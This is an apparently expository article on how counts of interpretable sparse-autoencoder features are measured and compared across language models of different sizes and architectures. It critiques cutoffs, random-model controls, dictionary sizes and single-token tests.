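A cutoff on activation strength, like the one used to compare Qwen2.5-0.5B with Llama-3.1-8B, can also skew the count. If one model's activation vectors are twice as long as another's and the researchers don't rescale them first, its latents will tend to fire twice as strongly and more of them will pass the cutoff, even if both models represent the same number of features.

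The choice of test passages also matters. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a latent that fires for both Socrates and Los Angeles, but on only one token in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90 percent chance of containing neither. A judge that always predicts "inactive" would then be completely accurate, and the latent's two meanings would go unnoticed. Researchers can avoid this by adding passages that activate the latent, some weakly and some strongly.

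A count also weights every latent equally, however much each contributes to the reconstruction. In the dictionaries Zhang and Wang examined, the ten most frequently active latents typically supplied 7.8 percent of the total activation on an input, and in some dictionaries over 30 percent. The latents with the largest shares were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. A dictionary can therefore have a high count even when the latents that contribute most to its reconstructions are poorly understood.

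### Words, meanings and languages

A latent that responds to every use of "bank" counts as clean under a scoring rule that tests for words, but not under one that tests for meanings. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, studied 407 words with at least two distinct senses. They judged that a latent did not distinguish two senses if its average activations for them differed by less than half a standard deviation. Among the latents active on these words, 18 to 32 percent in GPT-2 failed to distinguish the senses, depending on the layer, as did 19 to 36 percent in Pythia-410M. A GPT-2 dictionary four times as large gave nearly the same result, so increasing the dictionary size did little to separate the senses.

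One GPT-2 latent had an automatic label about adjectives and adverbs for sound or scale, but it fired on 47.5 percent of all inputs and responded similarly to both senses of 232 words, including "church", "kick" and "cell". A list of specific features based on such labels would have included it.

Testing in only one language can also hide failures. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, selected latents in Gemma-3-27B that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described a meaning. These latents failed to fire on Serbian translations up to four times as often as on English rewordings. They also missed Serbian sentences in Cyrillic letters up to 1.35 times as often as the same sentences in Latin letters. An English-only test could count all of these latents as clean concept detectors, although they detect their concepts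 unevenly across languages and scripts.

### An effective count based on entropy

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* avoids the cutoff by measuring how evenly activation is spread over the latents. If pᵢ is latent i's share of the total activation over a set of inputs, the effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The sum, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy. F is 4 when four latents have equal shares, and about 2.6 when one has 70 percent and the others have 10 percent each. Dividing F by the number of neurons in the layer gives a measure of superposition. In toy models, this measure correlated at 0.94 with a reference value calculated from the networks' weights.

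F can differ greatly from a count of clean features. Suppose 10 latents each have 9 percent of the total activation and another 990 share the remaining 10 percent equally. All 1,000 might pass a test of interpretability, but F is only about 22. A latent that mixes two unrelated concepts also contributes to F just like one that represents a single concept, and splitting a latent into two narrower ones raises F even if the model hasn't changed. Computing F requires no explanations or judges, but F depends on the autoencoder and doesn't test what any latent means.

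### Random models can pass the same tests

A useful control is to run the whole procedure on a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with the same model before training and with versions whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. One of these randomized versions kept the trained token embeddings. They trained TopK autoencoders on each model and scored 100 latents per autoencoder by fuzzing.

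For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. Both were well above the score of a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, and the control's score was close to chance. The test can therefore detect a complete lack of consistent structure, but its scores don't reliably show whether the model has learned anything.

Scores also rose with model size in the random versions. The random version of Pythia-70M scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and random models narrowed as size increased. Heap and colleagues made each dictionary 64 times as wide as the model, so larger models had larger autoencoders, and they suggest that these had more specific latents. Whatever the cause, a larger model can have more latents that pass an explanation test for reasons unrelated to learning, which affects any comparison of feature counts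 across model sizes.

These latents may still be meaningful. Text is sparse, because any given word is absent from most passages, and Heap and colleagues point out that a random network may largely preserve this sparsity. A latent that detects one token in a random network responds to something real in the input, but the network did not have to learn it. In trained models, latents fired on a wider variety of tokens in later layers, as abstract features should, while in random models most still responded to one or a few.

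Seed stability separates trained from random models more clearly than explanation scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a randomly initialized GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although explanation scores could remain high. Many latents that pass an explanation test on a random model would therefore not recur across seeds.

### Autoencoders that can barely learn

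Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and restricted the autoencoder instead. They froze the decoder directions at random values, froze the encoder at random values, or kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start (a "soft-frozen" decoder). The table shows the results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active per token, on a middle layer of Gemma-2 2B. Probing measures how well a single latent can identify a known property of a text. Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject without altering others.

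| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The average explanation score was 0.88 for the soft-frozen version and 0.90 for the fully trained one. With 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the chance that any of them starts within the permitted distance of a given feature's direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that an autoencoder can do well on these tests without finding the features' true directions.

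But the soft-frozen decoder can still learn a lot. A direction can combine 0.8 times its random start with 0.6 times a feature at right angles to that start and still satisfy the constraint. Its similarity to the feature is then 0.6, which is nearly thirty times the typical overlap of two random directions in this space, though still too low to count as a match in the seed experiments. A stricter limit of 0.95 lowers the highest similarity possible in this way to 0.31. Under that limit, explained variance fell to 0.69 and probing accuracy to 0.64, while the editing score fell only to 0.68.

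Explanation scores depend only on when a latent fires, which the encoder can still learn if the decoder is frozen. The frozen encoder is therefore the more relevant control for those scores. With it, about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7, so random firing patterns can look interpretable, but much less often than trained ones.

Fully trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance than restricted ones in all 30 comparisons, which covered two language models, several layers and several kinds of restriction. They did significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. Because groups of latents, rather than single ones, might represent concepts, Korznikov and colleagues repeated the probing test with five latents at a time. The fully trained versions were still only 3 to 8 percent better than the best restricted ones. Shi and colleagues distinguish describing a latent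 well from showing that the network uses it, which requires changing the feature and measuring the effect on behaviour.

### What a reported count must specify

At a minimum, a reported feature count needs the following details:

- the language model and the layer
- the dictionary size, the number of live latents, the sparsity rule and the average number of latents active per token
- the source of the training text, the number of distinct activation vectors and the total number processed
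- the number of seeds, the share of clean features that recur and the rule for matching them
- the test of cleanness, including its cutoff, how the researchers chose the passages, the languages covered and the model that judged the explanations
- the count that the same procedure gives for a randomly initialized copy of the model

Explanation scores can rise with model size even when none of the models has been trained, so a comparison across sizes needs a copy of each model with random weights.

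## What have comparisons across model sizes found?

Two comparisons from 2026 had opposite results. In one, the number of interpretable features rises 32-fold from the smallest model to the largest. In the other, the share of features for single words falls to about a tenth of its initial value. In both, the autoencoders and the strictness of the test changed along with the models.

### A 32-fold rise

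Zeng and colleagues applied one autoencoder design to four open models. They considered only the layers between about a quarter and three quarters of each model's depth. For each token, they estimated how much each layer's activation vector contributed to the model's prediction and kept the vector with the highest score. They then trained a TopK autoencoder on the selected vectors, using about 100 million tokens of the same web text for every model.

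They counted features on another 10 million tokens, using the test described earlier (an activation above 15 in at least four contexts). The table gives the results for all four models. The reconstruction error is the squared error divided by the squared length of the activation vector.

| | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model width (m) | 896 | 2,048 | 3,584 | 4,096 |
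| Dictionary size (D) | 7,168 | 16,384 | 28,672 | 32,768 |
| Active latents per token (k) | 32 | 64 | 128 | 128 |
| Latents that fired at least once | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 97.2% |
| Feature count | 433 | 5,319 | 13,229 | 14,022 |
| Yield | 6% | 32% | 46% | 43% |
| Reconstruction error | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The dictionary always had eight latents per coordinate of width, so wider models got larger dictionaries. Since the feature count is the dictionary size times the yield, any increase in the count splits into two factors:

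| Comparison | Increase in count | From dictionary size | From yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B to Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4× | 4.6× | 7.1× |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen2.5-7B | 30.6× | 4.0× | 7.6× |
| Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6× | 2.0× | 1.3× |

The researchers chose the dictionary size, which also limits how many features can be found. A dictionary of 7,168 latents could not have produced 13,229 features, however many the small model represented.

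The second factor comes almost entirely from one model. The yield rises by only a third between the two Llama models, and Llama-3.1-8B has a slightly lower yield than the narrower Qwen2.5-7B. Three models have yields between 32 and 46 percent and one has a yield of 6 percent, so the data don't show a steady rise with size.

Three seeds for Llama-3.2-1B gave an average of 5,319 features, with a standard deviation of 46. If seeds matter as little for Qwen2.5-0.5B, chance can't explain its low count. Tripling the training text raised the Llama-3.2-1B count by 5 percent, and switching to different text left it almost unchanged. The choice of layer and autoencoder mattered more. Ordinary TopK autoencoders trained on one layer at a time found between 2,675 and 3,135 features, depending on the layer. Across all these variations, the highest count for Llama-3.2-1B was 2.1 times the lowest. The 31-fold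 increase between the two Qwen models is much larger than that, but the 2.6-fold increase between the two Llama models is not much larger.

### Why most of the small model's latents failed

More than 6,700 of the 7,168 latents for Qwen2.5-0.5B failed the test, most of them probably because their activations didn't reach the required strength of 15 rather than because they fired too rarely. With 32 of 7,168 latents active on each token, the average latent fires about 45,000 times in 10 million tokens. The average for Llama-3.1-8B is 39,000. Some latents fire much less often, but the minimum of four contexts should exclude few of them in either model.

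This cut-off is the same for all four models, but the vectors it applies to have different lengths. Before training, Zeng and colleagues subtracted the mean of each activation vector's coordinates and divided by their standard deviation. The squared coordinates then average 1, so a vector with m coordinates has length √m. This length is about 30 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 45 for Llama-3.2-1B, 60 for Qwen2.5-7B and 64 for Llama-3.1-8B.

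If a latent supplies a third of the vector's length when its concept is present, its activation is 10 in the smallest model, 15.1 in Llama-3.2-1B, 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and 21 in Llama-3.1-8B. The latent fails in the smallest model and passes in the other three, although it supplies the same share of the vector's length in all four.

The vector's length also limits how many latents can reach the cut-off on the same token. Each latent's decoder direction has length 1, so an activation at the cut-off of 15 accounts for 225 of the vector's squared length. That squared length totals 896 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model, and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, the largest. If the active directions are at right angles to each other, at most 3 latents can reach the cut-off at once in Qwen2.5-0.5B and at most 18 in Llama-3.1-8B.

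The fixed cut-off of 15 may still be fair to narrow models, however. The number of active latents also grew with width, so the squared length available per active latent is nearly the same in all four models, at 28 for the Qwen models and 32 for the Llama models. A typical activation is therefore between 5 and 6, and the cut-off is two and a half to three times that. The test is biased against narrow models if a feature takes up a fixed share of the vector, but fair if the feature's strength is a fixed multiple of the average latent's. Counts at several cut-offs would help to distinguish these cases, but Zeng and colleagues used only one.

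The count also doesn't show that the rejected latents are hard to interpret. Zeng and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o score the clarity of 100 latents, but only ones that had already passed. They published scores only for Llama-3.2-1B, where the average was 4.44 out of 5. In a check of 100 latents, GPT-4o placed 23 in a category for punctuation, numbers, function words, word fragments and noise, and human annotators placed 19 there. Many latents in the count are therefore interpretable only in the sense that they follow a simple pattern in the text. The 433 latents in the smallest model could be more or less clear than the 14,022 in the largest, and the 6,700 rejected ones might include thousands of specific but weak features.

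Zeng and colleagues conclude that larger models "genuinely contain more decomposable factors". They argue that the method has not hit a fixed ceiling, because nearly all latents fire at every model size while the feature count keeps growing. But a latent can fire without matching a feature, and the test measures how strongly latents fire. The results show that autoencoders for the three larger models have far more latents that fire strongly on this scale. The evidence for the broader conclusion would be stronger if the advantage persisted with equal dictionary sizes and a cut-off adjusted for vector length. A control with randomly initialized models would also help.

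### Single-word features become rarer

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 3.9 million latents from public autoencoders for six models. They looked for latents that respond to a single word, such as "triangle" or "Manhattan", because interpretations of such latents are easy to check.

Their test uses the 20 tokens that activate a latent most strongly. It has three conditions:

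- The second-highest activation is at least 30 percent below the highest.
- The same token, ignoring capital letters, fills at least 60 percent of the 20 places.
- The token begins a word and is not a fragment from the middle of one.

This test is much more specific than a minimum activation strength, but it excludes most of what people hope to find with an autoencoder. A latent would fail even if it responded consistently to "impose", "enforce" and other words for applying rules.

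The share of latents that passed was 1.48 percent for GPT-2 Small, 0.47 percent for Gemma-2-2B and 0.14 percent for Gemma-2-9B. Cho and colleagues consider the two Gemma models the cleanest comparison because they belong to the same family and use the same tokenizer (the rule for splitting text into tokens). The two models' autoencoders also have the same dictionary size, 16,384. GPT-2 Small differs in all three respects.

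The figure for GPT-2 Small also needs caution because it divides 364 latents from all 12 layers by the 24,576 latents of one layer. Dividing by the latents of all 12 layers gives 0.12 percent. Of the 364 latents, 331 come from the first layer. The other 11 layers have 33 in total, or 0.13 percent of one layer's dictionary, which is almost the same as the figure for Gemma-2-9B. Most of the apparent decline from GPT-2 Small to the largest Gemma model therefore depends on a single layer.

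It is also unclear how the Gemma percentages relate to this one. Cho and colleagues define the share as the number of single-word latents divided by one layer's dictionary size. If they counted latents across the whole model, as they did for GPT-2 Small, the percentages amount to about 77 latents in Gemma-2-2B and 23 in Gemma-2-9B. But they report 0.50 percent for the first layer of Gemma-2-2B alone. That is more than the 0.47 percent for the model, so it can't be part of the same count. The 0.50 percent matches the result of a second test they used in other experiments.

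Dictionary size may also account for some of the decline. The dictionary for GPT-2 has 32 latents per coordinate of width, compared with 7.1 for Gemma-2-2B and 4.6 for Gemma-2-9B. When Cho and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of different sizes, the share of single-word latents rose from 0.8 percent with 4 latents per coordinate to 1.48 percent with 32. On that trend, GPT-2 Small would have a share of about 0.95 percent at the ratio used for Gemma-2-2B, which would shrink the gap between the two models from threefold to twofold. The same correction would reduce the gap between the two Gemma models from 3.4-fold to about 2.9-fold. This assumes that the GPT-2 trend holds for the other models.

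The share also depends heavily on the three conditions. Without the whole-word condition, 4,227 latents pass in GPT-2 Small instead of 364. With looser limits on the other two conditions as well, 7,171 pass. With the whole-word condition kept and stricter limits on the other two, 148 pass. The highest count is 48 times the lowest, for the same model and autoencoders.

### A 46-fold gap at similar model size

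Cho and colleagues found an even larger difference between two models of about the same size. The share of single-word latents was 46 times higher in Gemma-2-9B than in Llama-3.1-8B. The autoencoders came from different public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope.

A share 46 times smaller than 0.14 percent is 0.003 percent, or one latent in a dictionary of 32,768. If two latents had passed, the gap would have been 23-fold, so the exact ratio means little. However, a share this close to zero still needs an explanation.

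Cho and colleagues attribute this result to how the Llama Scope autoencoders were made. Their developers trained them with the TopK rule and then converted them to JumpReLU, which changed the distribution of activations. The test's first condition is sensitive to this change because it requires a relative difference of at least 30 percent between the two highest activations. The difference reached 76 percent in Gemma Scope but only 17 percent in Llama Scope.

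The second test compares a latent's decoder direction with the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input, and doesn't use activations. A latent passes if its direction is close enough to one token's embedding and if the gap between that token and the next-closest one is larger than for 99 percent of the layer's other latents. The table shows the results as a share of the latents in all the layers tested.

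| Model | Autoencoders | Dictionary size | Latents that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma Scope | 16,384 | 0.75% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 32,768 | 0.28% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope | 16,384 | 0.62% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 32,768 | 0.56% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma Scope | 16,384 | 0.55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Scope | 32,768 | 0.27% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Llama Scope | 32,768 | 0.35% |

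The 46-fold gap between Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B shrinks to twofold, and the decline from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B nearly disappears. Two kinds of autoencoder for Gemma-3-1B differ by a factor of 2.7, which is more than the difference between any two model sizes within Gemma Scope.

But the second test is poorly suited to comparing how common these latents are. Its 99 percent rule lets at most about 1 percent of a layer's latents pass, so the share that passes can differ greatly between dictionaries only if many of the top candidates fail the other conditions. The count also grows almost automatically with dictionary size. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, one dictionary had 158 single-word latents and another four times as large had 654.

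The second test found single-word latents in Llama Scope that the first test missed. It found 2,872 in Llama-3.1-8B, and all of them fired on their word at least once in a sample of 4,096 passages. When Cho and colleagues removed each latent's contribution from the activation vector, the model's score for the word fell in 88 percent of cases. Most of the 46-fold gap is thus a measurement effect, but some real difference could remain because the models also differ in developer and training data.

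### How one count can rise while another falls

The two comparisons don't contradict each other, because they measure different things in different dictionaries.

| | Zeng and colleagues | Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Latents that pass | Fire strongly in several contexts | Respond mainly to one whole word |
| Latents per coordinate of width | 8 for every model | 32, 7.1 and 4.6, falling with model size |
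| Layers | Roughly the middle half | All, with most of GPT-2's count in the first |
| Result | A number of latents | A share of one layer's dictionary |
| Trend with model size | Up | Down |

An invented example shows how both trends can occur together. Suppose a small model's dictionary has 10,000 latents, including 100 that respond to single words and 900 that respond to broader concepts. A larger model's dictionary has 40,000, including 80 for single words and 15,000 for broader concepts. If these are the latents that fire strongly, their number rises from 1,000 to 15,080, while the share of the dictionary that responds to single words falls from 1 percent to 0.2 percent.

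The pattern may reflect a real difference in larger models, since they can draw on more context and might devote more of their activation vector to meanings than to individual words. But the fixed dictionary size could produce the decline by itself. If a larger model has more features and the dictionary stays at 16,384 latents, a smaller share of those features can have their own latent, and the dictionary may no longer include one for "triangle". The model could still represent the word as well as before.

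One result from Cho and colleagues counts against the idea that concepts replace words. They also classified latents as responding to parts of words, to concepts or to several unrelated things, and fitted a trend to each group. For every tenfold increase in model size, the share of single-word latents fell to about 31 percent of its previous value and the share of concept latents to about 49 percent. The share of latents with several unrelated meanings stayed roughly constant. If this is right, clean latents of every kind become rarer in larger models, the reverse of what Zeng and colleagues found. However, the trends rest on three models, and Cho and colleagues present them only as a description. The trends also come from the same dictionaries, which shrink relative to model width as the models grow. A dictionary that is too small for its model has to combine features, so the autoencoders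 could be causing this result too.

### Larger models are harder to reconstruct

Researchers can compare reconstruction error across model sizes without testing how clean the features are. Gao and colleagues did this with a series of models of increasing size that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup, which removes several of the differences that complicate the other comparisons. They took activations from the same relative depth in each model, scaled every vector to the same length and kept 32 latents active per token. Larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

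Zeng and colleagues found a similar pattern under different conditions. Model width, dictionary size and the number of active latents all grew fourfold from the smaller to the larger Qwen model, and all doubled between the two Llama models. Although the autoencoder kept the same proportions within each pair, the error rose by about a quarter, from 0.17 to 0.21 for Qwen and from 0.24 to 0.30 for Llama. Greater width alone therefore doesn't seem to explain why larger models are harder to reconstruct.

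Either more features in total or more features active at once would explain it. Suppose a small model has 40 equally strong features active on each token and a large one has 80, all at right angles to each other. An autoencoder limited to 32 active latents per token, each matching one feature, can account for 80 percent of the squared length in the small model and 40 percent in the large one, even if both models have the same total set of features. The example fits the design of Gao and colleagues, who held the number of active latents fixed. It fits the Qwen and Llama results less well because the number of active latents grew with model size in those experiments, though the number of active features could have grown faster.

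Other factors also make the Qwen and Llama errors hard to interpret. The larger dictionaries were trained on the same 100 million tokens as the smaller ones, so each latent received less training. Zeng and colleagues also argue that their autoencoders discard parts of the activation vector that matter little for the next prediction, which raises the error without necessarily losing useful features. The low error for Qwen2.5-0.5B suggests that its autoencoder was not missing most of what the vectors contained, since it explained 83 percent of their squared length while producing only 433 features. Either the remaining latents carry much of that information below the cut-off, or a few strong directions account for most of the vector's length in this model.

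In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders for the instruction-tuned versions of three Qwen3 models of different sizes. Their evaluation covers reconstruction and the effect on the model's predictions, but it doesn't include a count of interpretable features for any of the models. The "millions" in the title match the number of latents. The smallest model alone has about 5.5 million, with a dictionary of about 65,000 at three positions in each of 28 layers.

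The settings for the residual stream would complicate a comparison even if somebody did count the features:

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary size | About 16,000 and 65,000 | About 16,000 | About 65,000 |
| Target number of active latents | 80 and 160 | 80 | 160 |
| Training tokens | 5 billion | 7 billion | 9 billion |
| Layers | All | All | First nine |

The 1.7B and 4B models can be compared at a dictionary size of 16,000 with 80 active latents, and the 1.7B and 8B models at 65,000 with 160, but only in the first nine layers. The amount of training differs in both comparisons.

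He and colleagues compared how strongly two of the models react to a single latent. In each model, they added the direction of one latent related to refusing requests to the residual stream. On a benchmark of safe and unsafe requests, the refusal rate for unsafe ones rose from 60 to 76 percent in the 1.7B model and from 69 to 95 percent in the 4B model. They conclude that larger models respond more strongly to this kind of intervention. But the refusal rate for safe requests also rose, to 10 percent in the smaller model and 52 percent in the larger one, so the larger model's latent had a stronger effect but not a more precise one. Because the test used only one latent per model, it doesn't show how many other such latents there are.

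### Do small and large models share their features?

Matching the features of a small model to those of a large one should reveal any that the small model lacks. Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B in *Semantic Convergence*. They paired the latents whose activations were most strongly correlated, then measured the similarity of the paired sets in two ways.

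The first measure, singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), finds combinations of directions in one set that correlate with combinations in the other. It is unaffected by how each model rotates its features. The second, representational similarity analysis (RSA), calculates how different each pair of features is within each model, then compares those differences between the models. It is therefore more sensitive to how the features are arranged relative to each other.

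Similarity was highest in the middle layers. SVCCA peaked at 0.73, between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger one, and was about 0.35 in the early layers. Random pairs scored below 0.04. RSA followed the same pattern but peaked at only 0.22. The two models' features thus span similar spaces overall, but their detailed arrangement is less similar.

Son and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that models of different sizes divide the world into broadly similar features, and suggest that researchers could develop interpretability tools on the 2B model and use them unchanged on the 9B model. But the agreement was uneven. SVCCA was 0.62 for latents related to emotions and time in one pair of layers, but only 0.03 for those related to countries and people in another pair, below the 0.13 for random pairings.

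The method can't determine how many features the smaller model lacks. In the main version, each latent has at most one partner, and pairing continues until one set runs out. In the other version, each latent in the smaller set gets its best match from the larger one, and several latents can share a match. Neither version requires a minimum correlation for a match. A feature that exists only in the 9B model would either get a poor partner or be left out of the comparison. Average similarity can therefore be high even if the smaller model lacks many features, particularly if those features are rare.

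Cho and colleagues compared single-word latents in GPT-2 Small and Gemma using their automatically generated explanations. They matched latents only if the similarity was at least 0.7, so some could remain unmatched. Only 87 of GPT-2's 364 latents, or 24 percent, had a counterpart in Gemma. The share was 33 percent for proper nouns and 14 percent for function words.

Here the larger model appears to lack features. GPT-2's unmatched latents respond to ordinary English words, which Gemma, with more than ten times as many parameters, can probably represent. More likely, Gemma's smaller dictionary had no separate latent for the word, the latent failed the strict test, or its explanation used different wording. The same three possibilities apply when a feature from a large model has no counterpart in a small one.

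## Can models of equal size organise their features differently?

A small model may represent the same feature as a large one but arrange it in a way that an autoencoder or a matching rule misses. Even models with the same width and number of parameters can arrange their features differently, and some arrangements hold fewer features than others. A low feature count could therefore come from how developers built and trained a model, even if a model of that size could hold more.

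### Mixed neurons in a layer with room to spare

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a neuron in an image classifier that fires for both lipstick and wild boars. The usual explanation is superposition, but Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that neurons can mix features even when each feature could have its own neuron. They call this incidental polysemanticity.

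Random starting weights, combined with a penalty that favours sparse activations, can leave two features sharing one neuron. At first, every feature has a weak random connection to every neuron. Training strengthens the larger connections and the penalty shrinks the smaller ones to zero, so the neuron with the strongest initial connection to a feature usually ends up representing it alone. By chance, two features may have their strongest initial connection to the same neuron. If both connections have the same sign, the features interfere and the stronger one pushes the other out. If the signs are opposite, each feature produces only a negative reading for the other. A ReLU removes negative readings, so the features don't interfere and both stay on the neuron.

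In a layer of m neurons, n features form about n²/2 pairs. Both features in a pair start with the same strongest neuron with probability 1/m, and their signs are opposite half the time, so about n²/(4m) neurons should end up mixed. For 256 features, that is 64 mixed neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments over this range agreed well with the formula.

The mixed neuron works like h = A − B in the earlier example of two features in one coordinate. In these experiments only one feature was present at a time, so A and B never cancelled and could share a neuron without interference. Unrelated features sometimes occur together in text, which should make language models less likely to put them in the same neuron, so the formula probably overstates the mixing in those models.

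Neurons can also be polysemantic when feature directions don't overlap. Suppose feature A adds (1, 1) to the activations of two neurons and feature B adds (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are at right angles, so each feature can be read without interference. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the directions of features, not by the behaviour of neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, points out that this mixing can occur even with equal numbers of features and neurons if nothing ties the features to individual coordinates. Activation functions such as ReLU and GELU partly tie them because they act on each neuron separately, but the residual stream has no such function.

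A sparse autoencoder learns directions, so it can find (1, 1) and (1, −1) as easily as directions aligned with individual neurons. It can also learn separate latents for features A and B when they point in opposite directions. Polysemantic neurons alone therefore cannot explain a low feature count.

### Width against depth

A standard transformer with L layers and width m has about 12Lm² parameters, excluding embeddings. A model with 24 layers of width 1,024 and one with 6 layers of width 2,048 therefore both have about 300 million. The wider model has twice as many dimensions for representing features in each layer, while the deeper model has four times as many layers in which to compute new features and remove old ones.

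An autoencoder trained on one layer finds only the features present in that layer. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025) traces how a small transformer trained on Python code predicts whether a list ends with one closing bracket or two. The token embeddings mark each opening bracket. An attention head in layer 2 averages these marks over the preceding text and writes the result, a measure of nesting depth, to the residual stream. A head in layer 4 then converts the depth into a signal that is active only inside nested lists. An autoencoder trained between the two heads could find the depth but not the final signal, although the model uses both.

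If a deep model spreads its features over more layers, each layer may contain fewer even if the total is the same. The count for Llama-3.2-1B was higher when the autoencoder could choose the layer for each token. This fits the idea, but it doesn't show how much the count would change if developers made a model of the same size deeper and narrower.

### Mostly zero weights

Gao and colleagues could trace the bracket circuit because they had set nearly all of the transformer's weights to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix, about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which made the model less likely to spread a feature over many coordinates.

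To measure the effect, they used 20 simple Python tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as possible while keeping its error below a fixed level, then counted the remaining connections. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with mostly nonzero weights) that predicted code equally well. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) also reports that many of the remaining weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models.

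The two kinds of model may still compute similar things. The bracket circuit averages over the text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list incorrectly. The model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability.

In models of the same total size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider, with the same number of layers, improved this trade-off. When the number of nonzero weights also stayed fixed, both the predictions and the circuits improved, because a wider model has more possible connections to choose from and fewer nonzero ones per neuron. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero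 weights.

Circuit size does not measure how many features a model has. Some units in the more complex circuits still mixed several concepts, and Gao and colleagues suggest that the models, with widths in the thousands, may have been too narrow, since sparse autoencoders can have millions of latents. If every feature had its own coordinate, a residual stream of width 2,048 could hold only 2,048 features at a time. A weight-sparse model could therefore be easier to interpret than a dense model of the same width but contain fewer features.

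### Experts that divide the features

A mixture-of-experts model keeps its weights dense but uses only some of them on each token. To study how this affects superposition, Chaudhari and colleagues gave toy networks 20 features of differing importance to store. A dense network with six coordinates represented 10 of them. A mixture of three experts with two coordinates each, using one expert at a time, represented 8. Any two features could interfere in the dense network, but in the mixture only features stored in the same expert could.

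They repeated the comparison with 100 equally important features and 20 coordinates in total. The dense network represented more features per coordinate and had a lower reconstruction error at every level of sparsity. The mixtures stayed close to one feature per coordinate, so their cleaner arrangement came partly from representing fewer features. The difference in error shrank as the number of experts rose from 4 to 20, but each expert also narrowed from five coordinates to one, so either change could be responsible.

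The starting weights of the router, which chooses the experts, also mattered. Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 networks of ten experts with random router weights and another 100 in which each expert started with its own group of features. Across each set of 100 networks, the experts stored a total of 706 features without overlap after the random start and 1,014 after the grouped start, or about 7 and 10 per network. The architecture and number of parameters were the same, so a lack of room can't explain the lower total.

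*The Expert Strikes Back* compares how well groups of 1 to 64 neurons detect 58 concepts in 12 trained language models. Single neurons detected these concepts much better in OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion per token, than in the dense model OLMo-7B. The advantage was larger in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6 percent of its experts on each token, than in Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 25 percent.

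The method may exaggerate this advantage. The researchers tested each expert's neurons only on tokens that the router had sent to that expert, so the router had already done some of the sorting. They also kept the best result from any expert in any layer, which gave the mixture-of-experts models more chances to produce a good neuron.

All experts add their outputs to the same residual stream, so features that never interfere inside the experts can still overlap there. The public autoencoders for both kinds of model could help test whether cleaner neurons lead to a higher feature count.

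### Related features that share directions

Interference can help when related features often occur together. Suppose features A and B always occur together, each at strength 1, in a layer with one coordinate, h. If both have weight 1/√2, then h is √2 when they are present, and multiplying h by 1/√2 gives the correct reading of 1 for each. Interference from B supplies half of A's reading. But if A occurs alone, both readings are ½, when they should be 1 for A and 0 for B.

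Weight decay also favours this shared arrangement because it needs smaller weights. The squares of its two weights add up to 1, whereas those for two separate directions of length 1 would add up to 2.

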